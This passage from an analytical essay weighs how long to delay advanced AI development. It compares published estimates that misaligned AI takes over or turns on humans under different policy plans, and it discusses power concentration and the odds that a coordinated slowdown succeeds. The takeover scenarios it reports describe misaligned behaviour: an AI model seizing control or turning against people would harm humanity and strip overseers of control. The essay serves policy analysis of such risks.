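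A small change to his timing rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the goal is for civilisation to survive, and each year of waiting carries a 0.1 per cent chance (an invented figure) that something other than AI destroys it. If the risk from AI starts at 30 per cent and falls by 20 per cent a year, the best delay is about 19 years instead of five. If the risk falls by only 10 per cent a year, it is about 33 years.

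These long delays depend on safety research progressing at the same rate and on nobody breaking the agreement, and both are doubtful. If governments can sustain a slowdown for only ten years, a policy that needs 33 years is no use, and trying to prolong the slowdown could lead to the kind of enforcement that Bostrom fears. The impersonal view strongly supports taking more time if people can do so safely, but it does not show that they can.

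Somebody who counts future generations should worry most about whether a trusted group's power would be permanent, and less about how pleasant its first decades would be. A harsh dictatorship that lasted 50 years would be a disaster for people alive today, but it would take up only a small part of a very long future. A mild but permanent one could prevent all later generations from choosing a better society, even if it suited most people alive today.

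### Why published probabilities do not fit the formula

It would be convenient to replace the invented figures with published ones. These estimates seem to be the most relevant:

| Estimate | What it describes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30% (Qubit, reporting on AI Futures) | Misaligned AI causes human extinction | No particular plan |
| Over 50% (Kokotajlo) | AI systems turn on humans | Current conditions |
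| About 15% (Kokotajlo) | Total catastrophe | Governments adopt Plan A |
| 7% and 75% (Greenblatt) | Misaligned AI takes over | Plan A and Plan E |
| 23% (nonplus) | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved |

With C at 23 per cent and v at 0.5, the formula gives an expected value of 0.80 if L is 10 per cent, and 0.22 if L is 75 per cent. Most of that difference arises because the estimates of L describe different outcomes. Extinction is only one form of losing control, and Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. So AI Futures' estimate of 10 to 30 per cent for extinction is compatible with Kokotajlo's belief that AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans. Using the extinction figure for L would leave out every future in which people survive but no longer control anything.

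The 23 per cent figure is the closest published match to C, but the formula requires separate values for a race and a handover. Solving alignment is also different from keeping human control, because people could keep control without solving alignment by not building anything they couldn't contain.

Greenblatt gives separate figures for different plans, but they don't directly measure the effect of adopting a plan. A world whose governments were alarmed enough to cooperate on Plan A would probably be more careful in other ways too, so some of the gap between 7 and 75 per cent may come from that alarm rather than from the plan.

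In a useful comparison, the same forecaster would estimate L and C under each policy, using the same definitions and the same assumptions about how fast AI improves. Combining one person's L with another's C can mix incompatible views of the future.

Even then, Larsen says that nobody has publicly worked through any alternative to Plan A in nearly as much detail, which makes hidden problems in the alternatives more likely. Larsen names four that might be as good: an indefinite halt, strict domestic regulation first, limits on each country's stock of AI chips, and an international project to develop frontier AI while regulation keeps every other project well behind. The last would centralise development a great deal, so even the main supporters of spreading power have not ruled out centralisation.

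People can also disagree about a complete halt even when they agree on how bad rule by a small group would be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written because he thinks people who use AI for alignment research are likely to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that would persuade leaders to switch to a halt. *AI 2040* expects a long halt to be unstable. Its disagreement with Soares is mainly about how hard alignment is and how long an agreement would last.

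Judging a plan also means considering how likely it is to happen, and the authors put that chance at 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the race is worth 0.60, a successful Plan A 0.80, and a failed attempt at Plan A 0.58 because it alarms rivals or wastes time. Attempting Plan A is then better than racing only if its chance of success is above about 9 per cent, which is within the authors' range. Greenblatt argues that even a partial or badly executed version of Plan A would help. If he is right, a failed attempt could still leave the world better off than the race would, and the low odds would not be a reason against trying.
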